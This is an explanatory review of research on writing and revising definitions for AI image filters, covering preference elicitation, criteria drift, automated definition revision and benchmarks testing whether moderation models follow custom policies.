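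Disagreement between models did indicate difficulty. The more three models disagreed on 825 utterances that the experts had already labelled, the less accurate their majority vote generally was. Prompting a model to imitate different experts hardly changed its answers, and models from the same company gave more similar answers than models from different companies. Using models from several developers should therefore help a user find disputed images.

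He and colleagues compared three ways of using the experts' time. The experts edited a model's proposed revisions to the codebook, answered a model's questions about the disputed distinctions, or labelled disputed utterances and explained their choices. In the last two cases, a model then used their responses to rewrite the codebook. The table shows how accurately the six models together labelled 4,032 other utterances with each codebook. Where the researchers tried several versions, it shows the best.

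| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts edited a model's revisions | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled disputed utterances with reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours for the whole project |

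The disagreements were of little use without the experts, because a model can detect that two labels could apply to the same utterance but has to guess which one the experts would choose. Editing didn't help much either, perhaps because the experts were reacting to a model's guess instead of deciding for themselves.

Each expert labelled only 60 utterances, so the researchers chose them carefully. For each of 12 target labels, they picked ten utterances one at a time, each time taking the one that added the most competing labels not yet covered. They used the entropy score only to break ties, because taking the highest scores could have produced ten examples of the same confusion. Image collections carry the same risk, since they may contain thousands of pictures of one popular kind.

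The results don't show that disagreement finds undecided cases better than other methods do. In the main comparison, no group had experts explain randomly chosen utterances, so the gain may have come mostly from the explanations. The experts also labelled the disputed utterances after the editing and the questions. Most importantly, they had already spent six months settling what each label meant. The study shows that disputed cases are an efficient way to get experts' decisions into a codebook, but people who are still forming their views might respond differently.

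The same calculation works for images and takes none of the user's time until the disputed cases are ready. However, it misses cases where the models agree with each other but not with the user. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Gemini and both Qwen models interpreted the short description of healthy food more broadly than users of the system did. The models therefore probably agreed on many of the pictures that these users rejected, and a search for disagreement would have skipped those pictures.

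### Asking instead of showing

A model can also ask users about their preferences directly. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls this generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 interviewed people in one of three ways: it wrote edge cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions about their general preferences, or asked open-ended questions.

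The 388 participants each spent five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For the articles, two further groups labelled existing examples. All participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said earlier. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8 and the person said no, the score was 0.2.

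The interviews did better than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, although the bread result could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably ask better questions and make better use of a written paragraph.

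GPT-4 predicted people's answers about email addresses slightly less well with the paragraphs they had written than without them. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", so the stated rule was narrower than the participant's own judgement.

People were also too confident about how much their paragraphs covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those describing their taste in articles rated coverage at 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread topic, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. A user's belief that a definition is complete is therefore weak evidence until they have seen difficult cases.

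### Questions for image generators

The most developed systems for asking users what they mean by an image description help them create images rather than sort them. The prompt "a rabbit near a cat" doesn't specify the breeds, the setting or the style, so an image generator fills them in. The same omissions would matter in a definition used to filter images.

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that ask the user questions before generating an image. A language model turns the request into a "belief graph", which lists the objects that may appear, their attributes and their relationships. Each entry has a probability and an importance score. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 35% chance that the user wants a fork in the picture. The type of cuisine gets a higher importance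 score than the type of wood.

One version of the system multiplies each entry's importance by its entropy and asks a multiple-choice question about the entry with the highest product. Another gives the graph to a language model, which writes the question. A third leaves out the graph and gives the language model only the conversation so far and some principles, such as avoiding repetition and keeping questions easy to answer.

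The researchers tested all three with a simulated user, a language model that had a detailed description of a target image and answered 15 questions about it. A vision model then scored how well the generated picture matched the full description, from 0 to 1. On a set of densely described images, the score was 0.37 when the generator worked from the short request alone. It rose to 0.51 with the multiplication rule, 0.57 with the graph and a free choice of question, and 0.66 with the principles alone. The explicit graph seems to have been a hindrance. The researchers found that the model relied too heavily on the importance scores, which were sometimes wrong, and that the multiplication rule sometimes led to questions about things the user had already mentioned.

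Human ratings favored the questioning systems less clearly. Raters saw images from the three questioning systems and the plain generator, and chose the one whose content was closest to the target. On the same set of images, they chose one from a questioning system about 79% of the time, slightly above the 75% expected if they had picked at random among the four. The advantage was clearer on a set of artistic scenes, at 87%.

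Later work has tried to ask more valuable questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's value as the expected quality of the result after hearing the answer, minus the expected quality without asking. For example, if the user wants a family breakfast scene for a furniture catalogue, a question about the table is worth more than one about the food.

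The same idea works for a filter. Suppose 2% of a collection is drawings, and the model's default for them has a 50% chance of being wrong for this user. Creamy salads make up 15%, and the default for them has a 20% chance of being wrong. A clear answer about drawings would correct an expected 1% of all judgements, and one about creamy salads would correct 3%. The system should therefore ask about the salads first, even though its default is less likely to be wrong for them.

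To teach a model to ask useful questions, Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed image descriptions, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewarded a small language model, Qwen3-8B, for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. After training, the model recovered 78.2% of the hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, up from 27.7%. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask questions, so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guessing.

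They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a person described a target image and answered questions for as long as they liked. People answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained model, compared with 4.90 with the untrained model, and finished about a minute and a half sooner, although the questions and answers were longer. The trained model's questions improved the similarity between the generated image and the target by 0.016, compared with 0.009 for the untrained model, on a scale where identical images score 1. These gains were much smaller than in the simulation, perhaps because people's first descriptions were already long, with a median of 74 words.

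All participants could look at the target image throughout. The simulated users in both studies also had a fixed description to consult. These experiments therefore test how well questions recover details that someone has left out. They provide little evidence about people who don't yet know what they want, and Pranav M R and colleagues say such cases need further experiments.

### When the user cannot picture the case

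When a question is asked in words, the answer depends on what the user imagines. Someone asked whether healthy food may contain cream might think of a spoonful on some berries and say yes, while the collection is full of pasta in cream sauce. The answer is sincere, but it is about a different case from those the model will classify. This problem is especially likely with questions about degree, such as whether "a little dressing" is acceptable.

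The tutoring experts had a similar problem when they each answered 36 questions without seeing the utterances behind them. Both rated the mental effort 7 out of 7, compared with an average of 3.5 for labelling actual utterances. But they also gave the questions 7 out of 7 for raising distinctions they hadn't considered, compared with 5.5 for labelling. Two people's ratings are weak evidence, but they suggest that abstract questions are good at revealing cases the user hasn't decided, and that examples make those cases easier to decide.

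*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem by attaching a picture to each answer. Someone who wants an app icon for a hiking club sees the question "What should be the main visual element?" above generated images of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails, and clicks on one. The system keeps the rest of each image as constant as it can, so that the user compares only the feature in question.

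It chooses each question by the formula

gain(q) = α × H

where H is the entropy of the user's likely answers, as a language model estimates them, and α is the influence of the feature on the final picture. A question with four equally likely answers has an entropy of 2 bits, and one with two equally likely answers has 1 bit. If the features' influences are 0.3 and 0.8, the gains are 0.6 and 0.8, so the system asks the question with fewer possible answers.

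In a study with 128 people who chose their own design ideas, half answered this system's picture questions and half wrote and revised prompts by themselves. The first group rated the match between the result and their idea at 21.84 out of 28, compared with 18.23 for the second group, and reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups. The first group found 53% of the questions useful. Because the second group received no questions, the study can't separate the benefit of the pictures from the benefit of being asked.

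This study included people who were still making up their minds, unlike the experiments with a fixed target. One participant first asked for a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. By the sixth image, the design combined pastel murals with bright pop art. Wen and colleagues say this contrast came from comparing pictures rather than from the original idea.

A designer of image filters could borrow this format by generating pictures of the same plate with increasing amounts of dressing and asking the user at what point it stops being healthy. Generated pictures can isolate one feature, which photographs rarely do. But they can also look cleaner than the images the filter will process, which may be cropped or cluttered, so the user should confirm the cutoff on real pictures from the collection.

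Questions in words are still better for matters that no single picture shows, such as the filter's purpose or whether to reject an image when in doubt. They can also cover things that are missing from the current collection but likely to arrive later. A sensible order is to ask a few general questions, write a first definition from the answers, and then search for borderline images and disputed cases. The user's labels and reasons can then be used to revise the definition.

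### How the chosen cases may steer the user

Users who haven't decided can be influenced, and every method here affects what they think about. To check for such influence, Li and colleagues compared how often people said yes to each test case after an interview with GPT-4 and after writing a paragraph alone, and found no shift. This is reassuring for a five-minute conversation, but the check compared group averages, so it would miss questions pushing some people towards yes and others towards no. The study also didn't involve images.

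Multiple-choice answers may steer people in a less visible way. In Wen and colleagues' study, participants chose "Other" in only 4.59% of answers, and 46 of the 64 never used it. The options may have covered what participants wanted. But the researchers note that "Other" required typing, while every other answer took one click, so some people may have settled for the nearest picture.

Agile Deliberation shows the model's classification and explanation before the user labels an image. This helps the user notice mistakes, but a user who is unsure whether a creamy salad should count may accept a fluent argument for rejecting it. He et al. instead hid the models' answers from the experts who labelled disputed utterances. For undecided cases, it seems safer to hide the classification until the user has answered, and the system can still reveal it afterwards to prompt them to reconsider.

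The other images in a batch can affect how the user judges each one. After five bowls covered in mayonnaise, a moderately dressed salad may look healthier than it would alone. A system could check for this by repeating a few images later among different ones and counting how often the user's answer changes. It could also mix some clear cases into each batch.

The system's influence on the user isn't always a fault. Someone who has never thought about fruit juice has no earlier judgement to distort, and may be glad to learn that a glass can contain as much sugar as a soft drink. A change of mind based on such a reason should survive a new set of pictures and a few days' delay better than one caused only by the order of the images or the model's choice of words.

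## Revising the definition after seeing the model's output

Labeling a batch of borderline images shows users where the model disagrees with them and what they think about cases they hadn't considered. Either can be a reason to rewrite the definition. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but have to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. For example, a user needs a rule about cream to label creamy salads consistently, but has no reason to think about cream until a creamy salad appears.

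In the study, which used text, nine practitioners who build products with language models tried EvalGen, a tool for checking a model's output automatically. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several possible checks for each one. The user gives some outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with these grades. In the test task, a model had to pick out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence.

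### Criteria drift

Grading outputs changed people's criteria, an effect the researchers named criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, at first rejected any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

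A user of a food filter adds a criterion when they see a picture of raw chicken and decide to exclude raw ingredients. They reinterpret a criterion when they keep the phrase "mostly healthy ingredients" but start to allow a spoonful of mayonnaise. Reinterpretation is harder to notice because the wording stays the same, but labels made before the change still follow the old interpretation.

Looking at examples first helped but didn't prevent drift. Two participants graded five to ten outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them discovered rules that the prompt hadn't included. A participant who had started with criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But the participants who graded first still kept refining their criteria as they graded more. When asked whether the finished checks agreed with their grades, the nine participants gave an average rating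 of 3.8 out of 7. The researchers attributed this low confidence mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

### Is drift learning or overfitting?

Drift may improve the criteria, but it could also overfit them to the examples on the screen. A user who has just seen twenty salads may write a detailed rule about dressings that gives odd results for soup. When the participants changed "all" proper nouns to "most", they may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage.

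Some evidence suggests that examples narrow people's attention. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for a chatbot's answers. Participants first wrote criteria after reading only the request, then could revise them after reading three answers. Five language models did the same. In the second stage, the criteria changed and became more alike, because both people and models wrote criteria about features present in the answers. The researchers warn that criteria written by models alone could overfit to flawed answers.

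The professionals' most specialised criteria came mainly from the first stage, before they had seen any answers, and drew on knowledge that no sample output would have supplied. One dietitian, for instance, wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A user who already knows something about the subject should therefore put that knowledge into the definition before looking at the model's decisions, and keep this first version to compare with later ones.

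A criterion prompted by an example isn't necessarily overfitted, since people have to notice a problem somewhere. The test is whether it still matches their judgement on new cases later. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, came closer to running that test. They asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but the participants didn't know it would return.

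Participants' ratings of the repeated idea were only moderately consistent across rounds, with a correlation of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. Between the rounds, the researchers tuned the AI system's selection of ideas to the first set of ratings. The new selection seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers corrected for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea.

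This is a reason not to fit a definition closely to one afternoon's labels, but it isn't clear evidence that ratings drift in one direction. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, so much of the inconsistency may have been noise. Nearly half the ideas in the second selection had also been in the first, which left little room for improvement. The weight people gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. If the same is true of images, a user's reasons may be a more stable basis for a definition than their individual labels.

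In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) observed 15 practitioners refining criteria for an AI judge over six tasks. The practitioners made their criteria more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their own judgements instead. The researchers recommend showing people varied contexts so that their criteria don't become too specific. For a food filter, this could mean testing a rule about creamy salads on soups, pasta and desserts before adopting it. If the user agrees with those results too, the rule probably reflects their view of cream in general.

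### From a short comment to a new definition

The Agile Deliberation system of Wang and colleagues automates much of the revision. After the user has labelled a batch of borderline images, it goes through these steps:

1. The user can add a short comment to any label, such as that a salad has too much cream but a light drizzle would be fine.
2. A language model expands each label and comment into a full rationale. It also receives the current definition, a caption of the image, and the classifier's decision with a short explanation.
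3. A language model combines the rationales and drafts five candidate definitions. A candidate can add an inclusion or exclusion, or edit an existing one.
4. The system classifies the images with each candidate. It keeps the three that do best on the current batch, then chooses the one with the highest F1 on all the labels so far.
5. The user sees the new definition and can edit it before the next round.

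In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the final choice is

d_{t+1} = argmax F₁(f_{d′}, L_t), over the candidates d′ in C_t

where C_t is the set of candidates in round t, f_{d′} is the classifier that candidate d′ produces, and L_t is the set of all images labelled so far.

The instructions for the second step are meant to stop the model from reading too much into a label. If the user has written a comment, the model should work out what the user wants to clarify without generalising far beyond it. If the user has only disagreed with the classifier, the model should look for the likely reason. It should be most cautious when the user agreed and wrote nothing, because the label then gives little evidence of the user's reasons. Under the instructions for the third step, the model should use short, simple sentences and favour small changes, such as adding a constraint or removing a misleading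 example.

A label alone has many possible explanations. Someone who rejects a creamy salad may object to the cream, the bacon on top or the size of the bowl. A comment rules out most of these, and the user can write it in casual language, which participants found easier than rewriting the prompt themselves.

The procedure has two weaknesses. The rationale depends partly on a caption, which may leave out the detail that bothered the user. Also, the five candidates in the published procedure are all modifications of the current definition, so a round can replace a good definition with a slightly worse one. Scores in the user study did fluctuate from round to round. Including the unchanged definition as a sixth candidate would be a simple safeguard.

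The system also carries only one definition forward. Other methods keep several promising versions, in case one that looks worse now leads to a better one later. Wang and colleagues chose the simpler method because users can follow it and it needs less computation, which shortens the wait.

### When one label decides the result

With so few labels, the choice between candidates can depend on a single image. Suppose a user has labelled 24 images, 10 of them in scope. Candidate A finds 9 of the 10 but also accepts 3 images that the user rejected. Candidate B finds 8 and wrongly accepts 1. F1 can also be written as

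F1 = 2 × right / (accepted + in scope)

which gives 18/22 ≈ 0.82 for A and 16/19 ≈ 0.84 for B. The system would choose B. However, A makes four mistakes and B makes three, so B wins by one image.

Suppose one of A's three false alarms is a salad with a drizzle of cream, which B rejects. The user marked it out of scope in the first round, when they wanted no cream at all, but has since decided that a drizzle is fine. If they correct the old label, the ranking of A and B reverses.

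| Labels | In scope | A: right / accepted | A: F1 | B: right / accepted | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 / 12 | 0.82 | 8 / 9 | 0.84 |
| Drizzled salad relabelled | 11 | 10 / 12 | 0.87 | 8 / 9 | 0.80 |

Candidate A may be the version that matches the user's current view of cream, and the outdated label would have eliminated it. The earlier screening on the current batch is even more sensitive to an outdated label, because a batch may contain only five images.

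In this example, relabelling one image can put A ahead of B only if one of them accepts the image and the other rejects it. Before choosing between two close candidates, the user should therefore look again at the images on which they differ. There are at least three here, because A accepts three more images than B does. Checking them takes less than a minute, and the user may well learn more from them than from a difference of 0.02 in F1.

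### When to relabel old images

The user's early label for the drizzled salad contradicts their later intent. Such labels are common, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2014 paper on structured labelling by Kulesza and colleagues, which found that even experts label inconsistently as their understanding of a concept develops.

An automatic procedure has no way to distinguish outdated labels from correct ones, so it fits the definition to both. In a study of filters for YouTube comments, *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) reports that participants noted fully automatic revision sometimes reinforced their outdated labels. When they took part in the revision, they could correct the labels, and one participant changed several after realising that the filter shouldn't have caught those comments.

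Some people also keep outdated standards on purpose. One of EvalGen's users twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. This hid the user's change of mind from the tool, although consistency is normally good in labelling. A user who notices this temptation should record the new judgement and revisit the earlier ones.

Several signs suggest that old labels need attention:

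- The user's latest comment contradicts a label from an earlier round.
- A candidate that states the new rule well does better on recent images than on old ones.
- The same old images count as mistakes after every revision.
- The drafts start to contain strange exceptions, such as allowing cream on pasta but not on potatoes, that no one asked for.

A user who changes their mind about cream needs to review only the labelled images that contain cream. This is much easier if every label has a short reason attached, because the user can then search the reasons for "cream" or "dressing". As with new borderline images, it helps to hide the classifier's decision until the user has answered. It also helps to hide the old label, which the user might otherwise repeat out of habit.

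A disagreement with the model isn't in itself a reason to relabel an image. If the user looks at the image again and still rejects it, the label is right and the definition or the model needs work. Changing the label would improve the score without improving the filter. If the user can't decide after a second look, they could mark the image as undecided and leave it out of the score until they have a rule for it.

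### Edits that fix one image and break others

A second danger is that an edit fixes the image the user is looking at but makes the results worse on others. To reject one salad with too much mayonnaise, someone might write "no white sauces", which would also exclude yoghurt. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants who edited their definitions by hand worried about this, and one feared that an edit "might overfit, making things worse in other images."

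Promptimizer has two defences against overfitting an edit to a single example. The first is to group mistakes before correcting them. A language model explains why each mistake occurred, and the system clusters similar explanations into failure patterns and proposes an edit for each cluster. For example, an edit that has to deal with six misclassified images of creamy dishes is less likely to depend on an accidental detail of one. The second defence applies when a user would rather correct a single mistake. The system offers possible reasons for the mistake and asks the user to choose or edit one.

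The second defence is to show the user the likely effect of each edit. Puffin, the version for YouTube creators, estimates how many mistakes each proposed edit would fix and how many it would introduce. An edit that fixes three mistakes and introduces three is usually not worth the extra text, unless the user cares much more about the three it fixes. The estimate covers only comments the user has labelled, so it can miss new mistakes in other comments.

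That limitation is more serious for Agile Deliberation, whose labels come from batches of borderline images. If an edit about cream accidentally excludes plain green salads, the labelled set may contain too few green salads to reveal the mistake. Users can guard against this by adding ten or twenty obvious cases, both in and out of scope, and checking them after every edit. Software developers use regression tests in the same way, to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

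Sixteen people compared Promptimizer with a fully automatic method that used their labels to revise the same starting prompt. After three rounds, the average F1 was practically the same, at 0.756 with Promptimizer and 0.749 with the automatic method. All 16 still preferred Promptimizer, mostly because it gave them control, and rated its improvements as more effective.

The F1 score printed for Promptimizer is too high for its printed average precision (0.717) and recall (0.599). F1 can't be higher than the average of the two, which is 0.658, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. As in the earlier comparison of prompts, rules and labels, participants labelled the test comments first, so any later change of mind counted as an error. But some participants simply corrected the first mistake they saw, and people may overrate a filter they have worked on. The study shows that users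 value control over revisions, but it doesn't show that their control makes the filter more accurate.

### Corrections scattered through a chat

Many people revise their instructions without a special tool, by correcting a chatbot. They might ask it to find healthy food, then add that juice doesn't count, then that a little cheese is fine. After ten messages, the full definition exists only as a series of corrections, some of which replace earlier ones.

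Language models have handled such conversations badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the loss came from spreading the information over several messages, not from the rewording.

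Two messages were enough to cause the problem. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early, make assumptions about what the user hadn't said yet, and then rely too much on their earlier attempts. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in the middle. In a conversation about healthy food, a model could easily give too little weight to an exclusion mentioned halfway through.

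The models' reliability fell more than their ability. In the best 10% of attempts at an instruction, performance was only 16% lower than with the complete instruction. But the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled, so one successful conversation is weak evidence that the next will go well.

Repeating the requirements at the end of the conversation recovered only part of the loss. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

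| Form of the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The last two rows contain the same information as the second, but the model's earlier answers are still in the conversation. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to ask the model for a summary of everything they have told it and then take that summary to a new conversation. The user should read the summary first, because the model may have dropped a correction or kept one that the user later withdrew.

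The effect is probably smaller for an image filter, because the researchers expect classification to be affected less than tasks that require writing something new, though they tested no images. All 15 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow long conversations much better. Even if a model handles the conversation perfectly, rewriting the definition as one text is useful because a filter usually judges each picture in a separate request, which won't include a correction that exists only in an old chat. One text is also easier to read, test and restore if an edit goes wrong.

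### When to stop

Revision could continue indefinitely. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising questions. They compare the process to how courts refine the law as new cases arrive. But a definition can be useful without being final, and at some point another round of labelling is no longer worth the user's time.

One sign that it is time to stop revising is that the user has reviewed two or three varied batches in a row without adding a criterion or changing their mind. Another is that the best candidate definitions differ on only one or two images, or that each edit introduces about as many mistakes as it fixes. If the remaining mistakes are on images that the definition already covers clearly, adding more text is unlikely to help, because the model isn't applying the existing text.

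The user can also measure their own consistency by relabelling 20 of their earlier images after a few days, without seeing the first labels. If they reverse 3 of the 20 and can't give a new reason for the changes, some of their labels are little better than guesses. If a definition then disagrees with their labels on about 3 images in 20, the labels may be too unreliable to show whether another definition is better. Fitting the definition more closely to them would mostly reproduce arbitrary choices from one labelling session. If the user does have a reason for the changes, they have found another criterion and should do one more round.

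Stopping revision is also easier to justify when mistakes do little harm. The YouTube creators who tested Puffin for three weeks wanted precise control over filters that would remove comments from their public channels, but preferred convenience for filters that only collected interesting comments for them to read. Someone choosing recipe photographs for their own use can stop much sooner than a platform that deletes people's pictures.

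The user should revisit the definition when the model, the source of the images or the purpose of the filter changes. A short record of each revision, with the date, the reason and the images that prompted it, helps the user see whether a new problem calls for a new criterion or is a case they have already decided.

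## Checking whether the model follows the definition it was given

A model can still make mistakes when the definition covers every image and the user is sure of the right answer for each. It may misread the image, or rely more on what it learned in training than on the definition. The user can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the definition has a gap. If the definition was already right, adding a sentence won't help, and the extra length can make the model apply the other criteria less reliably.

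Ordinary test scores often can't show whether a model is following the rules it was given. A model that blocks a photograph of a wound may be applying the rule about wounds, or it may block such photographs regardless of the rules. Researchers test this by giving the model the same photograph under different rules.

### The same picture under different rules

*PolicyShiftGuard* introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark built on 28 content policies. Each policy covers one of seven kinds of risk, such as violence or privacy, for one kind of platform. For example, a social network's privacy policy allows a group selfie, but a street-map service's blocks it because the faces are recognisable. Each of the 2,000 test questions shows the model one of 265 images with seven policies, one per risk, and asks whether the image breaks any of them. For 262 of the images, the right answer is "block" in some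 questions and "pass" in others.

Since the right answer is "block" in exactly half of the questions, a model that blocks everything has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 67 out of 100. The benchmark therefore adds a stricter measure. For each image and risk, it collects the pairs of questions whose right answers differ and calculates

s = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

The Policy Shift Score is the average of s over all images and risks that have at least one such pair. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores about 25.

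| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

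The smallest Qwen model has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but only because it blocks most images regardless of the policy. Llama Guard and GuardReasoner-VL, both trained specifically for moderation, hardly ever changed their answer correctly when the policy changed. People who answered the questions without seeing the labels were right 88% to 90% of the time, so the task is difficult but doable. Newer models may do better.

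### What size and training changed

Larger models did better, but the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL still scored only slightly above random guessing. Letting a model reason before answering also helped somewhat, raising Qwen3.5-35B's score from 18.6 to 29.8, but it increased the time per image from about 0.1 to 13 seconds.

Training on matched pairs made a much bigger difference. The last model in the table started as the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 4.8. Its developers first trained it on images with policies in varying order, so that it couldn't rely on a rule's position in the prompt. They then showed it the same image under one policy that blocks it and another that allows it. Part of the training penalty was

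max(0, m − [u(blocking policy) − u(allowing policy)])

where u is the model's score for the answer "unsafe" and m is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears only when the score is higher under the blocking policy by at least m. Without this term, the same additional training left the model with an F1 of 59.2 instead of 76.9. That was below the 72.9 it had reached after the first stage, so more examples alone did not teach it to follow a changed policy.

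The trained 7B model still did badly on one unfamiliar policy, which is meant for a bank's identity checks and blocks every picture that does not show an identity document or a bank card. A landscape photograph breaks this policy, although it looks harmless. The trained model was right on only 15.3% of these questions, compared with 92.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 51.3% for GPT-5.4.

The Policy Shift Score does not detect this failure. The right answer to every question about the bank's policy appears to have been "block", because a small model that never correctly blocked anything scored 0% on them. Without any "pass" questions, there are no pairs to count. A user whose definition reverses the answer a model would normally give should therefore test the reversed part separately, even if the model scores well on following policies.

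### Small changes to the picture

A good test also needs pairs of nearly identical pictures that require different answers. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, built SafeEditBench from about 60 unsafe images. An image editor changed only the offending part of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled both versions under five policies, from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss.

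The table shows F1 scores, except under L1, where no image is unsafe and the figures are accuracy.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4V, 9B | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
| QwenGuard, 7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
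| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The high scores on the right are less impressive than they look. Under L5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a model that flags every image would have an F1 of about 74. GLM-4V probably flagged nearly every image under L5, since it flagged all of them under L1. The low scores under L2 and L3 are partly due to the small number of unsafe images, which makes high precision difficult.

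QwenGuard, a model fine-tuned for moderation, did worse than the general Qwen model under all five policies. In one case, the policy explicitly allowed guns in museum exhibits, but QwenGuard flagged a revolver in a display case. Its explanation listed firearms as a violation and didn't apply the exception.

Piao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a single policy prevents a model from adapting to others. The L1 result fits this, although a model trained only on examples whose correct answer is "safe" could hardly learn anything else. Fine-tuning on L5 did much less harm. Accuracy under L1 fell by 7 points and F1 under L2 by 1 point, while the scores under L3 and L4 rose slightly.

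The alternative to fine-tuning was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers under the stated policy. It left the model's behaviour under other policies mostly intact, but F1 under L5 rose only to 72.9, compared with 84.4 after fine-tuning. A version trained this way on a larger moderation dataset improved from 41.7 to 62.4 on a separate test of recognising unsafe images. However, it did not become better at following a changed rule. Its Policy Shift Score on PolicyShiftBench was 4.0, slightly below the starting model's 4.8.

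### Moderators that accept a custom policy

Several recent image moderators let users supply the policy when they run the model. For *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a moderator on six different questions about each image, because training on a single question had made earlier moderators lose their general understanding of images. They then tested it on eight categories missing from its training data, including gambling, alcohol and cults, giving it a written policy and four text examples for each category.

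The 8B version did about as well as GPT-4o on the new categories and much better than two other specialised moderators. Its performance peaked at four examples and then declined. The 2B version kept sorting pictures into the categories from its training, even when the prompt defined new ones. The test shows that a moderator can learn an additional category from text, but not whether it would start allowing something it had learned to block.

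NVIDIA's moderator accepts an image and a free-form policy together. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.85 for following custom policies, compared with 0.83 for the best competing model, but both benchmarks used for this average contain only text. The image tests, in which the model scored 0.81 against 0.68 for the next best, measured whether it recognised generally harmful requests. Neither result shows how well it applies a user's own policy to an image. Asking the model to explain its reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 in a scenario about games but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in one about films.

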